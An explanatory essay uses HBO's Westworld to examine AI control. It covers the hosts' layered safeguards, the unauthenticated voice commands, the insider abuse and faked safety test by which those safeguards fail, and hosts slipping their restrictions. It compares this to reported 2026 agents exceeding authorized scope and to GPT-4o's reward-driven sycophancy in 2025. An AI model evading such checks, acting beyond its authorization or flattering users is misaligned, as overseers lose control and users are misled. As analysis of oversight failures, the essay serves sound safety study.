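# Control, prediction and steering in HBO's Westworld

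## The series, its four seasons and its main characters

*Westworld* is an American science fiction series that ran on HBO for four seasons and 36 episodes, from October 2, 2016 to August 14, 2022. Jonathan Nolan and Lisa Joy created it and ran it throughout. They took the premise from a 1973 film of the same name, which the novelist Michael Crichton wrote and directed. In both versions a company called Delos operates a theme park modeled on the Wild West, where wealthy visitors can shoot, rob or sleep with androids that look human. The series calls the androids hosts and the visitors guests. A day in the park costs $40,000, as The New Republic noted in its 2016 review, and guests can act there without consequences. The hosts' programming stops them from hurting a guest, and every night technicians repair them and wipe their memories.

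The series begins in a park where code controls the androids, called hosts, and follows some of them as they escape that control. In the third season, a forecasting machine in the outside world turns out to be steering ordinary people's lives. In the fourth, the hosts write scripts that humans follow.

The average audience for *Westworld* fell from 1.8 million in the first season to 0.3 million in the fourth, and HBO canceled the show on November 4, 2022, less than three months after the last episode. A month before the cancellation, Newsday reported, Nolan had said he hoped for a fifth season to end the series properly. Without one, the plot stops at a cliffhanger, and any claim about what the series concludes about people and machines has to allow for the fact that the story is unfinished.

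In May 2026, TheWrap's *‘Westworld’ Movie in the Works at Warner Bros. From Screenwriter David Koepp* reported that Koepp, who wrote the screenplay of *Jurassic Park*, is writing a remake of the 1973 film for Warner Bros., with no director lined up. The remake would not finish the HBO story. Hindustan Times' *‘Westworld’ movie* found no official plan to continue the series, though it quoted Nolan's earlier remark that he and Joy would still like to complete what they started.

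### The four seasons

Every host follows a loop, a storyline it repeats each day with limited room to improvise. Nolan borrowed the idea from background characters in video games, who follow their routines whether or not a player is watching. The park runs more than a hundred interlocking storylines at once, so a change to one host's day disturbs the others.

**Season one** takes place mostly in the 2050s, with unmarked scenes from some thirty years earlier. Robert Ford (Anthony Hopkins) directs the park. He built the first hosts with a partner, Arnold Weber, who came to believe that they could become conscious and tried to stop the park from opening. Arnold gave the oldest host, Dolores Abernathy (Evan Rachel Wood), the personality of a killer named Wyatt, then had her shoot the other hosts, Arnold himself and finally herself. The park opened anyway, and three decades later Dolores is a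 rancher's daughter living the same day over and over, while Maeve Millay (Thandiwe Newton) is the madam of the local saloon. After Ford issues a software update called the reveries, both women start to recall memories the technicians thought they had erased. Bernard Lowe (Jeffrey Wright), the head of programming, investigates the hosts' odd behavior and discovers that he is a host himself, a copy of the dead Arnold. Charlotte Hale (Tessa Thompson), who represents the Delos board, schemes to smuggle the host code out of the park and push Ford into retirement. A sadistic regular guest, the Man in Black (Ed Harris), hunts for a hidden "maze". He turns out to be an older William, the hesitant newcomer in the scenes set thirty years earlier. In the finale Maeve boards the train out of the park but turns back because of her memories of a daughter, and Dolores kills Ford in front of guests and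 investors as he announces his new storyline.

In **season two**, the hosts rise up. Dolores and her followers massacre guests and strand the staff. She also has her lover, the host Teddy, reprogrammed into a more violent soldier, and he kills himself rather than live that way. *HBO's Remake of a Classic Sci-Fi Film Turns 10* (2026) singles this out as a betrayal of her own cause. Dolores takes Bernard to the Forge, a secret Delos store of data about the guests. The company has been recording their behavior to build models of them, as part of a project to make humans immortal. Maeve searches for her daughter and helps her and other hosts escape into the Sublime, a virtual world that humans cannot enter. William, who can no longer tell guests from hosts, kills his own daughter, believing she is a host. At the end, Bernard builds a host copy of Hale's body for Dolores, who takes the real Hale's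 place and leaves the park with several host minds, including Bernard's.

**Season three** moves to cities outside the park. A company called Incite owns Rehoboam, a machine that forecasts individual lives and acts on the forecasts. The machine's creator, Engerraund Serac (Vincent Cassel), believes it keeps humanity from destroying itself. Dolores wants to bring it down. She has rebuilt her old body and put copies of her mind into several others, including the false Hale and a double of Incite's head of security. Her human ally is Caleb Nichols (Aaron Paul), a former soldier who gets by on construction work and petty crime. Serac recruits Maeve to fight Dolores. Bernard, whom the public believes to be human and blames for the massacre, tries to work out what Dolores is planning. The public learns what Incite has been doing and revolts, and Dolores sacrifices herself to defeat Serac.

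In **season four**, the false Hale takes Serac's place. She began as a copy of Dolores but now has her own aims, and the other characters call her Hale. Over about a generation, she spreads an engineered virus that makes people obey hosts' orders, which are broadcast as tones. More than two decades on, a woman named Christina (Wood again), who writes storylines for a video game company, begins to suspect, correctly, that real people are living them out. Christina is a program, a reworked version of Dolores that Hale made to manage a docile population. Bernard and Maeve join forces with the outliers, people whom the virus does not control. A host copy that has replaced William then wrecks the tone system and sets humans and hosts killing each other. With humanity close to extinction, Hale uploads Christina's code to the Sublime, where Christina recovers her identity as Dolores. The series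 ends with her decision to run one last simulated game to see whether anything of humankind can survive.

### Crichton's film and the question of blame

The 1973 film tells a much simpler story of lost control. Its park has three sections, Western, Medieval and Roman, and costs $1,000 a day in an imagined 1983. Small faults appear in two sections and spread. A mechanical rattlesnake bites a guest, a serving woman refuses an advance, and then an android knight kills a man in a sword fight. The supervisors cut the power, which traps them in the control room, where they suffocate. The androids keep running on reserve power, and one of them, a gunslinger played by Yul Brynner, pursues the surviving hero through the park until fire destroys it.

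In Crichton's film, nobody plans the machines' failure. They break down as a ride might, and the film barely explains why. The critic Vincent Canby complained in 1973 that the best explanation it offered was an epidemic of "central mechanism psychosis." According to The New Republic, Crichton had no interest in the philosophical side of artificial intelligence, and his gunslinger is frightening because it has no soul. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on *Westworld* calls the park's corporate builders "incompetent rather than hubristic."

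But Crichton thought audiences had missed the importance of the managers' decision to keep the resort open. He said the film was as much about that decision as about the robot that runs amok. In the scene he pointed to, the managers have seen the faults and discuss closing the resort, but they keep it open because they do not really believe the worst will happen. So people share the blame even in the 1973 film, though only for negligence.

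The series replaces the film's negligence with intent, chiefly by adding Ford. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction notes that he does not appear in the film and likens him to Prospero, the magician who controls everyone else on his island in Shakespeare's *The Tempest*. Ford's motives are unclear early in the first season. According to Inverse's *Westworld’s Prescient Warning Couldn’t Survive The Streaming Wars*, his official reason for loosening the restrictions on the hosts was to make their dealings with guests feel more authentic, and whether he was knowingly undermining his own creation is one of the season's best puzzles. The finale mostly solves it when Ford tells Bernard that he has been carrying on Arnold's project and that the hosts needed a way to defend themselves. He leaves Dolores the gun that killed Arnold and says that what she does next is up to her.

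Ford is not the only one scheming. Arnold had already used a host as a weapon to sabotage the park's launch, and the board's agents, who want Ford's code without Ford, are working against him even though he is their park director. Even Maeve's escape may not be her own idea. Bernard tells her that her wish to leave is part of her programming, but she refuses to believe him. If he is right, her apparent break for freedom is partly the execution of a person's plan.

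In both the film and the first-season finale of the series, the control room loses power and locks its occupants in. In the film, the supervisors cause this themselves while trying to stop a malfunction, whereas in the series it happens as Ford, who knows the system best, begins his last storyline. For anyone using *Westworld* to think about real technology, the difference matters because the two failures call for different precautions. Better maintenance and a manager willing to close early might have saved Crichton's park. Neither would have helped much against Ford, who outranked the engineers and wrote much of what they were maintaining. Delos would have needed some check on its own director, but its board seems to have responded to this problem only by trying to steal from him.

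The series also shifts the viewer's sympathies. J. J. Abrams, one of the executive producers, suggested telling the story from the hosts' side, and Nolan and Joy went so far as to replace Brynner's black-clad killer robot with a black-clad human who torments robots. Viewers of the film hope the operators will regain control, but viewers of the first season mostly hope they won't, because the hosts are the victims for most of it. This makes good drama, but it also biases viewers against control well before any argument about control begins.

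### Control and capability

In the study of AI risk, an AI system is under control when the people responsible for it can limit what it does, notice when it exceeds those limits, and correct it or switch it off. These measures should still work if the system has aims of its own and acts to avoid correction, which is hard to achieve. If a system behaves well only because its aims happen to match its operators', their control has not yet been tested.

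The definition doesn't specify who those responsible people are, and Rehoboam shows why this matters. A machine could obey its owner faithfully and still run the lives of millions of people who never agreed to it and can't switch it off. The owner would have the machine under control, but everyone else would have lost some control over their own lives.

A system's capability is what it can do when it tries, or when somebody gets it to try, such as writing a working program or talking a stranger into something. Capability is separate from what the system is inclined to do and what its makers allow. A very capable system may be safe to use, and a fairly weak one can do damage if nobody can stop it.

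The hosts show why it helps to distinguish capability from restriction. Inverse describes them as physically incapable of harming a guest, which is what the park would like its customers to believe, but the hosts shoot guests in the finale with the same bodies. Dolores could aim and fire a gun before the park opened, when Arnold had her kill him, and a restriction in her code kept later guests safe. Maeve's capabilities and restrictions both change, as she coaxes and threatens two technicians into raising her intelligence settings and then uses her added intelligence to get around the limits that remain.

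## How the hosts are kept safe and kept to their scripts

Two kinds of programming, behavioral constraints and loops, shape what a host does in the park. A behavioral constraint is any part of a host's design that stops it from acting in a given way, whatever storyline it is in. A loop lays out a course of action. In Dolores's loop, for example, she wakes up, rides into the town of Sweetwater, drops a can of milk, meets Teddy and goes home. The characters in the series rarely distinguish between the two kinds.

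The easiest way to tell a host's safety limits from its script is to give it a new story. Ford does this to Teddy in "The Stray," the third episode. Teddy starts out as a gunslinger who feels guilty about something he can't name and dreams of running away with Dolores. Ford uploads the memory of a sergeant called Wyatt who became a mass murderer, and soon Teddy rides out with a posse to hunt him. His loop has changed almost completely, but he still can't kill a guest.

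Loops can vary. The game writer Emily Short, in *These Violent Delights*, describes stories that repair themselves because several characters can fill the same role. The blogger Wyrd Smythe (2018), in *Westworld: S1E3*, gives an example from "The Stray." A bandit host named Rebus stops Dolores in the street on behalf of a guest, Teddy comes out of the saloon to face them down, and the guest loses his nerve. If the guest had shot Teddy, or someone else had kept Teddy busy indoors, the day would have continued along another branch. The master's thesis *These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends* says that a loop depends on the host's occupation and restarts at the end of the day if no guest has interacted with the host.

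Even a host's small talk can be scripted. In one of the first season's private interviews, Dolores asks her interviewer about his son. When he orders her to explain the question, she says that personal questions are "an ingratiating scheme." Later he tells her to drop all scripted responses and only improvise. She then gives an answer about who she is, but when he asks where it came from, she doesn't know. The interviewer is Arnold, some thirty years before the season's main events, though Castleton (2016), in *'Westworld' Grapples with the 'Voice of God'*, took him for Bernard, as the series meant viewers to.

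Keeping a host on its loop does not make it safe. The bandits' loops are full of gunfights, which guests survive only because the constraints hold. Dolores, however, leaves her loop at the end of "The Stray" and stumbles into William's camp without threatening anyone. A host that goes off script therefore disrupts Delos's story but does not necessarily put anyone in danger.

### The layers of control

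The most important constraint is the rule against harming guests, which the fan encyclopedia Fandom describes in three different ways. It says that hosts cannot hurt any living thing that isn't a host, that they cannot do a human permanent damage, and that they cannot kill humans. The weaker versions fit what happens on screen better. Hosts beat up William's companion Logan in the outlying town of Pariah, and a host's bullet knocks William down in Sweetwater and bruises him. The guns provide part of this protection, since they fire real bullets at hosts and slow ones at humans. So the rule allows pain but forbids lasting injury, and it depends on the park's software identifying who is human. Hosts and guests look alike, so someone has to label each one as host or human, and that label can be changed.

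Hosts also have a reflex to protect guests, in addition to the rule. Delos's terms and conditions promise that every host has a "Good Samaritan reflex", which Lisa Joy explained in an interview reported in The Independent's *Westworld: Can guests kill other guests?* (Hooton, 2016). If one guest in a bar fight mistook another for a host and was about to stab him in the back, a nearby host would join the fight and take the knife. Joy admitted that a guest could still fall off a cliff. A horse won't throw anyone to their death, though, because every animal in the park except the flies is also a host.

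Hooton wondered how a host would stop a speeding bullet, and what would happen with no host nearby. The park has ten hosts for every guest, which helps with the second problem but not the first. Short was more skeptical, because she had seen many scenes where hosts failed to break up violence between humans. The Good Samaritan reflex does work when the Man in Black threatens Ford and Teddy stops him. Tayag, in *'Westworld''s Good Samaritan Reflex Doesn't Apply to Humans*, suggests that the reflex is also the root of Ford's belief that hosts are morally purer than people, which seems to overstate the importance of a safety feature.

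Staff can also control a host by talking to it. Fandom's *Voice Command* lists 17 entries. "Freeze all motor functions" pauses a host, "analysis" makes it passive and compliant, and a phrase about "deep and dreamless slumber" puts it to sleep. Other commands make a host erase a conversation or turn off its event log, and Arnold used both to hide his meetings with Dolores. He also used a line from *Romeo and Juliet*, "These violent delights have violent ends," to trigger his own killing. The list describes no password or other check on the speaker. The Week's *Westworld recap* calls verbal programming a rather obvious vulnerability and notes that hosts can use it on one another. Dolores's father Peter passes her the *Romeo and Juliet* line, and she passes it to Maeve.

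The nightly memory wipe keeps hosts on script and guests safe. Dolores can only live the same day again with conviction if she has forgotten the last one, and a host who can't remember what a guest did to her has no reason to want revenge. Delos also guards against careless technicians by making hosts take any leftover memories for dreams, as Elsie Hughes, a programmer on Bernard's team, explains. This safeguard stops working once older memories start returning.

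Hosts also fail to register things that don't belong in their world. When Bernard shows the outlaw Hector pictures of modern life, Hector says they don't look like anything to him. This filter helps keep hosts in their loops, since a cowboy who understands a photograph of a modern city has good reason to doubt everything else he knows. Peter breaks down in the first episode after finding such a photograph that a guest left behind. But the filter also hides things from management. Hosts carry out most of the park's surveys, and their programming makes them ignore a cottage where Ford keeps unregistered hosts, so the cottage is missing from the maps.

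Backstories control hosts by giving them reasons to follow their scripts. Elsie calls them the cornerstones of a host's life. Clementine, who works in Maeve's saloon, believes that she is supporting her family, who have a farm where nothing grows, and that in a couple of years she will move them somewhere cold. This belief keeps her at the saloon, so Delos doesn't need a wall. Teddy's guilt stops him from leaving with Dolores whenever she suggests it, and Ford tells him that he never will, because his job is to keep her where she is. This kind of control takes little effort and is very hard for the host to notice. Bernard grieves for a dead son, and when he learns that he is a host, he cites his son as proof that he can't be one.

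Staff adjust a host's personality on a tablet. According to Fandom, there are 20 attributes, each on a scale from 1 to 20, including loyalty, meekness, aggression, cruelty and "bulk apperception," the show's term for general intelligence. The settings make some behavior more or less likely without ruling anything out. Staff also change them for commercial reasons. The storyline writers raise Maeve's aggression because she isn't winning over enough guests, and nobody seems to treat this as a safety decision. Maeve later gains access to the same controls.

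Permissions determine which hosts may use which tools and weapons. When Teddy tries to teach Dolores to shoot, she can't pull the trigger because she lacks what the park calls a weapons privilege. In another case, Elsie and Ashley Stubbs, the head of security, are tracking a woodcutter who has wandered off when they find his companions at a campsite, sitting around an unlit fire and complaining. Romper's *Who Is the Stray on Westworld* explains that the hosts' programming requires them to eat dinner before they head back to town. They need wood to make a fire for dinner, but only the missing woodcutter has permission to use the axe.

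The loop calls for dinner, and the constraint keeps axes away from most hosts. Each instruction makes sense alone, but together they produce what programmers call a deadlock, in which every step waits for another that never comes. A person would have gathered sticks, eaten something cold or gone home hungry. The hosts can't improvise that much, and swapping roles, as Short describes, doesn't help when only one particular host has permission to use an axe.

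Recaps differ on where the axe rule came from. Starrymag's *Westworld – The Stray* describes it as a new restriction, added after the bloodshed in Sweetwater in the first episode, which Elsie explains to Stubbs. In Smythe's account, Elsie complains about the restrictions and Stubbs defends them, saying that weapons privileges "must be doled out selectively." If Starrymag is right about the timing, Delos added a safety rule to stories whose writers had assumed that anyone could chop wood, without checking which stories it would break.

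The crudest safeguard is an explosive in one of the lower vertebrae of each host's neck, which goes off if the host leaves the park. Staff can't remove it, but they can build a new body without one, and Maeve forces them to do this by burning her existing body.

### The park's safety argument

Delos's website told guests that they would never be at risk of bodily harm. With all these layers in place, the promise rests on an argument with three premises:

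1. Each layer works. A host without permission can't fire a gun, a host under a sleep command stays asleep, and so on.
2. The layers fail independently. Whatever breaks one of them leaves the others standing.
3. The people who can issue commands are trustworthy.

If all three are true, a guest comes to serious harm only when several unrelated things go wrong at once. Suppose, using invented numbers, that three layers each fail once in a thousand dangerous moments. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a billion such moments. Now suppose one person can switch off all three, and does so once in ten thousand such moments. The risk is then about one in ten thousand, a hundred thousand times higher, and a fourth layer under the same person's control wouldn't lower it.

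The axe case is consistent with these premises, since the permission held and nobody got hurt. But it shows that the layers can leave hosts stuck. A park full of stuck campsites can't sell tickets, so a manager who keeps finding them will want to let more hosts use axes.

Dolores and the fly are a small but awkward case for the first premise. In the first episode, a member of staff ends an interview with Dolores by asking, "Would you ever hurt a living thing?" (as worded in Mode's *westworld lines*, a table of dialogue from the show). She answers no, but at the end of the episode she kills a fly that lands on her neck. Flies are the only animals in the park that aren't hosts, so apart from humans they are the only creatures on which a rule against hurting living things could be seen to work. The rule may have covered flies and failed, or it may have only ever covered humans, in which case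 Dolores's answer was false, whether or not she knew it. Either way, asking a host about its constraints is a poor way to check them, yet Delos does this as part of its routine quality control.

Dolores breaks a more serious safeguard two episodes later. Rebus drags her into a barn, and she shoots him, hours after she was unable to fire Teddy's gun. Recaps differ on the details. In Castleton's, she pulls a revolver out of the hay, while in The Week's she takes Rebus's own. The Week identifies the voice telling her to kill as the Man in Black's, and Smythe identifies it as Dolores's. They agree that she could not fire earlier and now can, and no member of staff appears to have given her permission. Since Rebus is a host, she has not broken the rule against harming guests, but she has overcome on her own a restriction that Delos had placed in front of that rule.

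The missing woodcutter's behavior is harder to interpret. Elsie and Stubbs find him at the bottom of a ravine. Elsie puts him to sleep, and Stubbs climbs down and starts sawing off his head to take back for analysis. The host wakes up, knocks Stubbs down and climbs out. He lifts a boulder over Elsie, then smashes it into his own head until he collapses.

The sleep command failed, which counts against the first premise regardless of how one interprets the rest. Frame Rated presumes that a core part of the host's programming stopped him from murdering Elsie and made him turn the violence on himself. On this reading, one safeguard failed and a deeper one worked, as it should under the safety argument. Smythe thinks the host was destroying evidence. Castleton and The Week leave both possibilities open.

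Later episodes favor the second reading. They reveal that Theresa Cullen, the head of quality assurance, was using the woodcutter to send data out of the park by satellite, which would give somebody a good reason to want his head destroyed. If that is why it happened, it is far from clear that any safeguard saved Elsie. The host may have spared her only because killing her wasn't part of his task. Someone watching from the edge of the ravine couldn't tell the two explanations apart, and an engineer who assumed the safeguard had worked would then be mistaken.

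Ford's last storyline undermines the second premise the most. According to Fandom, the opening of season two explains that the hosts became able to kill because Ford programmed them to read all humans as hosts. The rule against harming humans is still there, but it no longer applies to anyone. For the same reason, the park's guns fire at full force, since they slow their bullets only for targets that count as human. The hosts' reflex to protect guests presumably stops working too, because they no longer recognize anyone as a guest. These seemingly separate protections all relied on people being labeled as human.

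Bernard's killing of Theresa in the seventh episode breaks the third premise. Fandom's *Trompe L'Oeil* and TVmaze's *Trompe L'Oeil Recap* agree on the main events. Bernard leads Theresa to Ford's unmapped cottage. She asks about a door, and according to Fandom he asks, "What door?" In a laboratory below, she finds the design plans for Bernard himself and shows them to him, but they don't look like anything to him. Ford comes in and explains that hosts can't see things that will hurt them. Theresa tries to call for help, but her phone doesn't work. Ford tells Bernard to deal with her, and Bernard beats her to death.

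It is unclear how Ford got around the rule against harming humans. He may have exempted Bernard from it, or his orders may outrank it. The answer hardly matters for the safety argument, because many of the other layers did exactly what Ford built them to do. The filter on Bernard's perception hid the door and the fact that he is a host, and the same kind of filter in the surveying hosts had kept the cottage off the maps. On Ford's orders, Bernard brought Theresa there and killed her. In the next episode, Ford had Bernard make the death look like an accident, then wiped his memory of it. Delos could have tested these layers for years without finding a fault or making Theresa any safer.

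Theresa, the head of quality assurance, had herself abused the system a few hours earlier by faking a safety test. She and Charlotte Hale, who are trying to get rid of Ford, stage the test for him and Bernard. A host whose code makes him register as human beats Clementine, a technician resets her memory, and they run the scene again. This time Clementine attacks first, then ignores Stubbs's order to freeze, and he shoots her. The rule against harming humans, the memory wipe and the freeze command seem to fail in turn, and Theresa blames Ford's new software for letting hosts hold on to grudges. Bernard later tells her that the test was a sham, with obvious signs of human tampering in Clementine's code, but he admits he shares her worry that nobody fully understands the hosts.

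Delos has many layers of control over the hosts, but very little of the system limits the people who operate it. A command that needed two people's approval, a log that no spoken phrase could turn off, and surveys carried out by humans would each have made it harder for Ford to have Theresa killed.

### Coded rules and trained behavior

Castleton concluded from "The Stray" that a single line of code stops the hosts from running wild. Current AI models contain no such line. Developers train them by adjusting billions of numbers until the outputs come closer to what they want, and none of those numbers is a rule that an engineer could read and confirm is switched on. Short observed after the first season that the hosts seemed to involve a lot of hard-coding, while real progress in AI was coming from processing very large amounts of data. The show isn't entirely consistent about this. When Dolores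 can't explain her own answer to Arnold, Smythe remarks that the hosts are starting to look like neural networks.

Developers do write rules down, but they use them as a target for training. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models, a long document about how Claude should think and behave. The company uses it to produce and rank example responses for training. It includes a short list of things Claude should never do, whatever the context or instructions, such as help anyone build weapons capable of mass casualties. These prohibitions are the closest equivalent to the park's constraints. For most other matters, Anthropic prefers to cultivate judgment, arguing that rules can't anticipate every situation and lead to bad results when a model follows them rigidly. The hosts at the campsite illustrate the second problem.

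The constitution's prohibitions also limit only Claude's own actions. They forbid it to help with a biological attack, for example, but don't require it to do whatever it takes to prevent one, so Claude can always satisfy all of them by declining to act. Delos gave its hosts both a rule against harming people and a reflex to intervene to protect them, and the two could easily conflict in a crowded bar fight.

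OpenAI's *Model Spec*, first published in 2024 and revised several times since, deals more directly with who may give orders. It ranks instructions by their source. At the top are rules from OpenAI that nobody else can override. Next come instructions from the developers who build products on a model, and then those from users. Text that a model comes across on a web page or in a file has no authority by default, even if it is phrased as a command. The hosts seem to lack this check when Peter whispers a line of Shakespeare to Dolores and she passes it on.

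Ford would be a problem under either document, though Anthropic's partly addresses cases like his by telling Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate power. A host successfully trained on such a text might have refused to kill Theresa. But whoever controls the training can also change the text or train on a different one. The third premise therefore still applies, but to the people who decide what the model learns rather than those who give it commands.

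A working permission always stops Dolores from firing, whereas training only makes behavior more or less likely. A model that has behaved well in ten thousand tests may still behave differently in a situation unlike any of them. Developers therefore also put conventional software around their models, including filters on requests, closed test environments and limits on which tools a model can use. These safeguards resemble the park's boundary and its axe permissions, and they raise the same question of whether they would fail independently.

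In 2026 the combination still wasn't reliable. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August, dealt with agents that had gone beyond what the company had authorized. In September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped a planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. Nobody had ordered these models to misbehave, as Ford does with the hosts, and OpenAI had trained them to stay within their limits.

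## The reveries update and what it changed

In the first episode, Bernard and Elsie are examining Clementine when Bernard notices a gesture he hasn't seen before. Ford has added it to a routine software update without telling anyone. He calls these gestures reveries, and hosts draw them from their own past. Westworld Wiki's *The Original* explains that the nightly wipe purges a host's memories without overwriting them, so they remain until something new replaces them, much as a deleted file can remain on a computer's disk. The reveries let a host take a hand movement from those memories without, in theory, reliving the scene it came from.

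The stated purpose was commercial. Bernard tells Elsie that tiny details like these make guests fall in love with the hosts. Lee Sizemore, who runs the storylines, thinks the hosts are already too lifelike and complains to Theresa that only Ford and Bernard want to make them more so. He also offers her his support if management changes, and she brushes him off.

Delos had given the update to a tenth of its hosts, about 200, when the trouble started. Smythe infers from this that the park has 2,000 hosts, and Westworld Wiki puts the number of guests at 1,400. That is fewer than one and a half hosts per guest, which is hard to reconcile with the ten-to-one ratio mentioned earlier. Software companies often release an update to a small group first. This is sensible because it limits the damage, as long as any faults appear quickly and stay in the machines that received the update. In the park,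 the faults appeared quickly but spread beyond the updated hosts.

### The first faults and the recall

The first host to fail is Sheriff Pickett, who is leading two guests, Craig and Lori, in pursuit of the outlaw Hector. He stops beside a corpse, repeats himself and seizes up as if he were having a stroke. Lori insists on turning back, and the couple leave him standing there. Smythe noticed that the malfunction happens when a fly lands on the sheriff's cheek, and wondered whether he wanted to swat it but couldn't because of a safety rule, though nobody on screen confirms this.

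Theresa suspects the update and wants to pull every host that has it. Sizemore protests that losing 200 hosts at once would wreck his storylines. When Theresa asks whether guests are in danger, Bernard assures her that hosts can't violate their core programming, and she agrees to wait for a diagnostic. His answer is true as far as anyone knows at this point, but it doesn't explain why the sheriff froze.

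Then Walter, one of the bandits who regularly raid Dolores's ranch, shoots the other hosts around him and pours milk over a dead one while two guests hide. (Westworld Wiki sets this in a saloon, TVmaze's *The Original Recap* in a cabin.) Bernard points out that Walter kills hosts all the time and hasn't hurt a guest. Theresa replies, more convincingly, that hosts should only make minor improvisations, and this wasn't minor. Two episodes later, Elsie works out that the hosts Walter killed had all killed him in earlier runs of the story, so he was taking revenge for deaths he shouldn't have remembered. He had also been talking to somebody called Arnold, who wasn't there.

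Theresa orders a recall. To keep guests from noticing, Sizemore brings forward Hector's raid on Sweetwater by a week and makes it twice as bloody, which gives the staff an excuse to carry away a lot of bodies. The guests love it, and one of them, Craig, shoots Hector in the neck before he can deliver the speech Sizemore wrote for him, then poses for a photograph with the corpse.

Peter Abernathy, Dolores's father, causes the most alarm. He finds a guest's photograph of a woman in a modern city and shows it to Dolores, who sees nothing odd about it. He sits up with it all night and in the morning tells her he has a question he's not supposed to ask. He then seizes up, urges her to leave and whispers in her ear. When Ford examines him at headquarters, Peter first calms down and explains that his purpose is to look after his daughter, then says he must warn her about the things people do to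 her. He starts quoting Shakespeare, promises revenge and grabs either Ford (according to Westworld Wiki) or Bernard (according to TVmaze).

Bernard admits that nobody programmed any of this. Ford explains that Peter once played the leader of a cannibal cult who liked to quote poetry. Bernard realizes that he is hearing fragments of Peter's earlier roles. Ford says there's no cause for alarm and walks out.

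The staff clear all the updated hosts to return to the park except Walter and Peter, whom Bernard puts in cold storage. A host who used to play a bartender replaces Peter as Dolores's father, and she says good morning to him as usual.

### Why the hosts did not go back to normal

Rolling back an update restores the earlier version of the software. In the park, this could at best close the route that the reveries had opened to a host's old memories. It would not remove the memories, which predated the update. After the premiere, TV Fanatic's *Westworld Season 1 Episode 1 Review* (2016) already called a successful rollback highly unlikely in hosts that Delos had erased and reprogrammed so many times.

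The recall also relied on a list of 200 hosts, which couldn't track the spread of the line from *Romeo and Juliet* that Dolores's father, Peter, had whispered to her. She could repeat it to hosts that had not received the update. She told a technician what her father had said and that it meant nothing to her. He accepted her answer, and she went back to the ranch.

The finale makes the rollback look even more hopeless. Maeve finds Bernard among the decommissioned hosts and has him repaired. According to Showbiz Junkies, he tells her that she has woken up before, that there have been a handful of hosts like her over the years, and that most of those with memories go insane. She asks him to take her memories away, and he says he can't without destroying her. So the staff had no healthy version of Maeve to restore. Dolores's case is similar. Before the park opened, according to Westworld Wiki,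 she solved Arnold's maze, a test of empathy and imagination, after an earlier reveries update that Arnold had written himself.

### An inquiry with too many culprits

By the middle of the season, several people are secretly tampering with hosts for unrelated reasons, so any of them could be causing a host's strange behavior.

Ford openly causes much of the confusion. He is rebuilding part of the park and rewriting hosts' backstories, including Teddy's, for a new storyline called *Journey Into Night*. Investigators spot odd behavior by comparing what a host does with its script, which is difficult when the park's director keeps changing the scripts and has the authority to do so.

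Elsie traces the smuggling to Theresa through the woodcutter's transmitter and phones Bernard to tell him. In a second call, according to Criminal Element's recap, she reports that somebody has changed the prime directives of the older hosts so that they can lie to humans and hurt them. She thinks Theresa is involved in that too, though by the end of the season Ford is a far more likely suspect. Elsie never gets to follow it up, because someone grabs her from behind while she is still collecting evidence. Bernard later remembers that he grabbed her.

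Theresa and Charlotte Hale make things worse with their staged test, in which Clementine appears to remember a beating and take revenge. The test is faked, but its conclusion is roughly correct. Walter had already taken revenge for things that Delos had wiped from his memory, and hosts with old memories later kill people. But Bernard sees through the test, which gives him good reason to doubt its conclusion. The fraud also gives Ford a way out. After Theresa's death he truthfully blames her for the tampering, and her smuggling provides an ordinary motive. Hale can't easily object because she was involved in both the tampering and the smuggling.

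Maeve wins over two technicians, Felix Lutz and Sylvester, who raise her intelligence to the top of the scale, change other settings she asks for, and hide this from their bosses. While looking at her code, they find that somebody with much higher access has already changed it. The earlier changes carry Arnold's name, though he has been dead for more than thirty years.

In the finale, Bernard reads the code and finds a storyline called "Escape." It includes recruiting other hosts, which Maeve had thought was her own idea. She refuses to believe him and says she's in control. How much of the escape was scripted is unclear. A script that has Maeve recruit allies can't specify in advance what Felix will say when she threatens him, so presumably she had to work out a good deal for herself, as hosts do within any loop. Her decision to get off the train is the best candidate for a free choice,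 because the storyline seems to have called for her to reach the mainland.

Felix and Sylvester were breaking the rules, as they believed, but they were also carrying out a step in somebody else's plan. Investigators who caught them would have found two guilty men, a full confession and altered settings, and might well have stopped before discovering that plan.

### Three kinds of unexpected change

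When a system starts misbehaving after an update, its overseers need to work out which of these has happened:

1. A side effect is new behavior that the update causes and nobody wanted.
2. A released ability is something that the system could already do, or already tended to do, until the update removed whatever was holding it back. Nobody planned to release it.
3. A concealed change is one that somebody makes on purpose while hiding it, or hiding what it is for, from the people who oversee the system.

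If somebody intended a behavior and kept quiet about it, it's a concealed change. For any other behavior, if the old version would have behaved the same way under the right conditions, the update released an ability. Otherwise, the behavior is a side effect. A single update can produce all three, since the labels apply to individual behaviors.

The labels are useful because each problem needs a different remedy. Restoring the old version should remove a side effect, but it only hides a released ability, which may return with the next update or a clever enough user. If someone concealed a change, restoring the old version leaves that person in place, possibly in charge of the restoration.

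Each kind has a counterpart in real AI systems from 2025.

### Side effect: ChatGPT's flattery

OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 24 and 25, 2025, and started withdrawing it on April 28. The new version flattered people. It also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025). *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the affair, said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

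The cause lay in how OpenAI trains its models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and made changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings sometimes favor agreeable answers.

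The offline evaluations, which run a model through fixed sets of questions on things like math, coding and personality, gave generally good results. In the A/B test, a small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and no test in the launch process measured sycophancy. The only warning came from some of the expert testers who chat with each model before release. They thought its behavior "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the test results and launched the model, a decision it later described as wrong.

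By Sunday, two days after the rollout finished, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to let concerns about behavior block a release even when the metrics are good.

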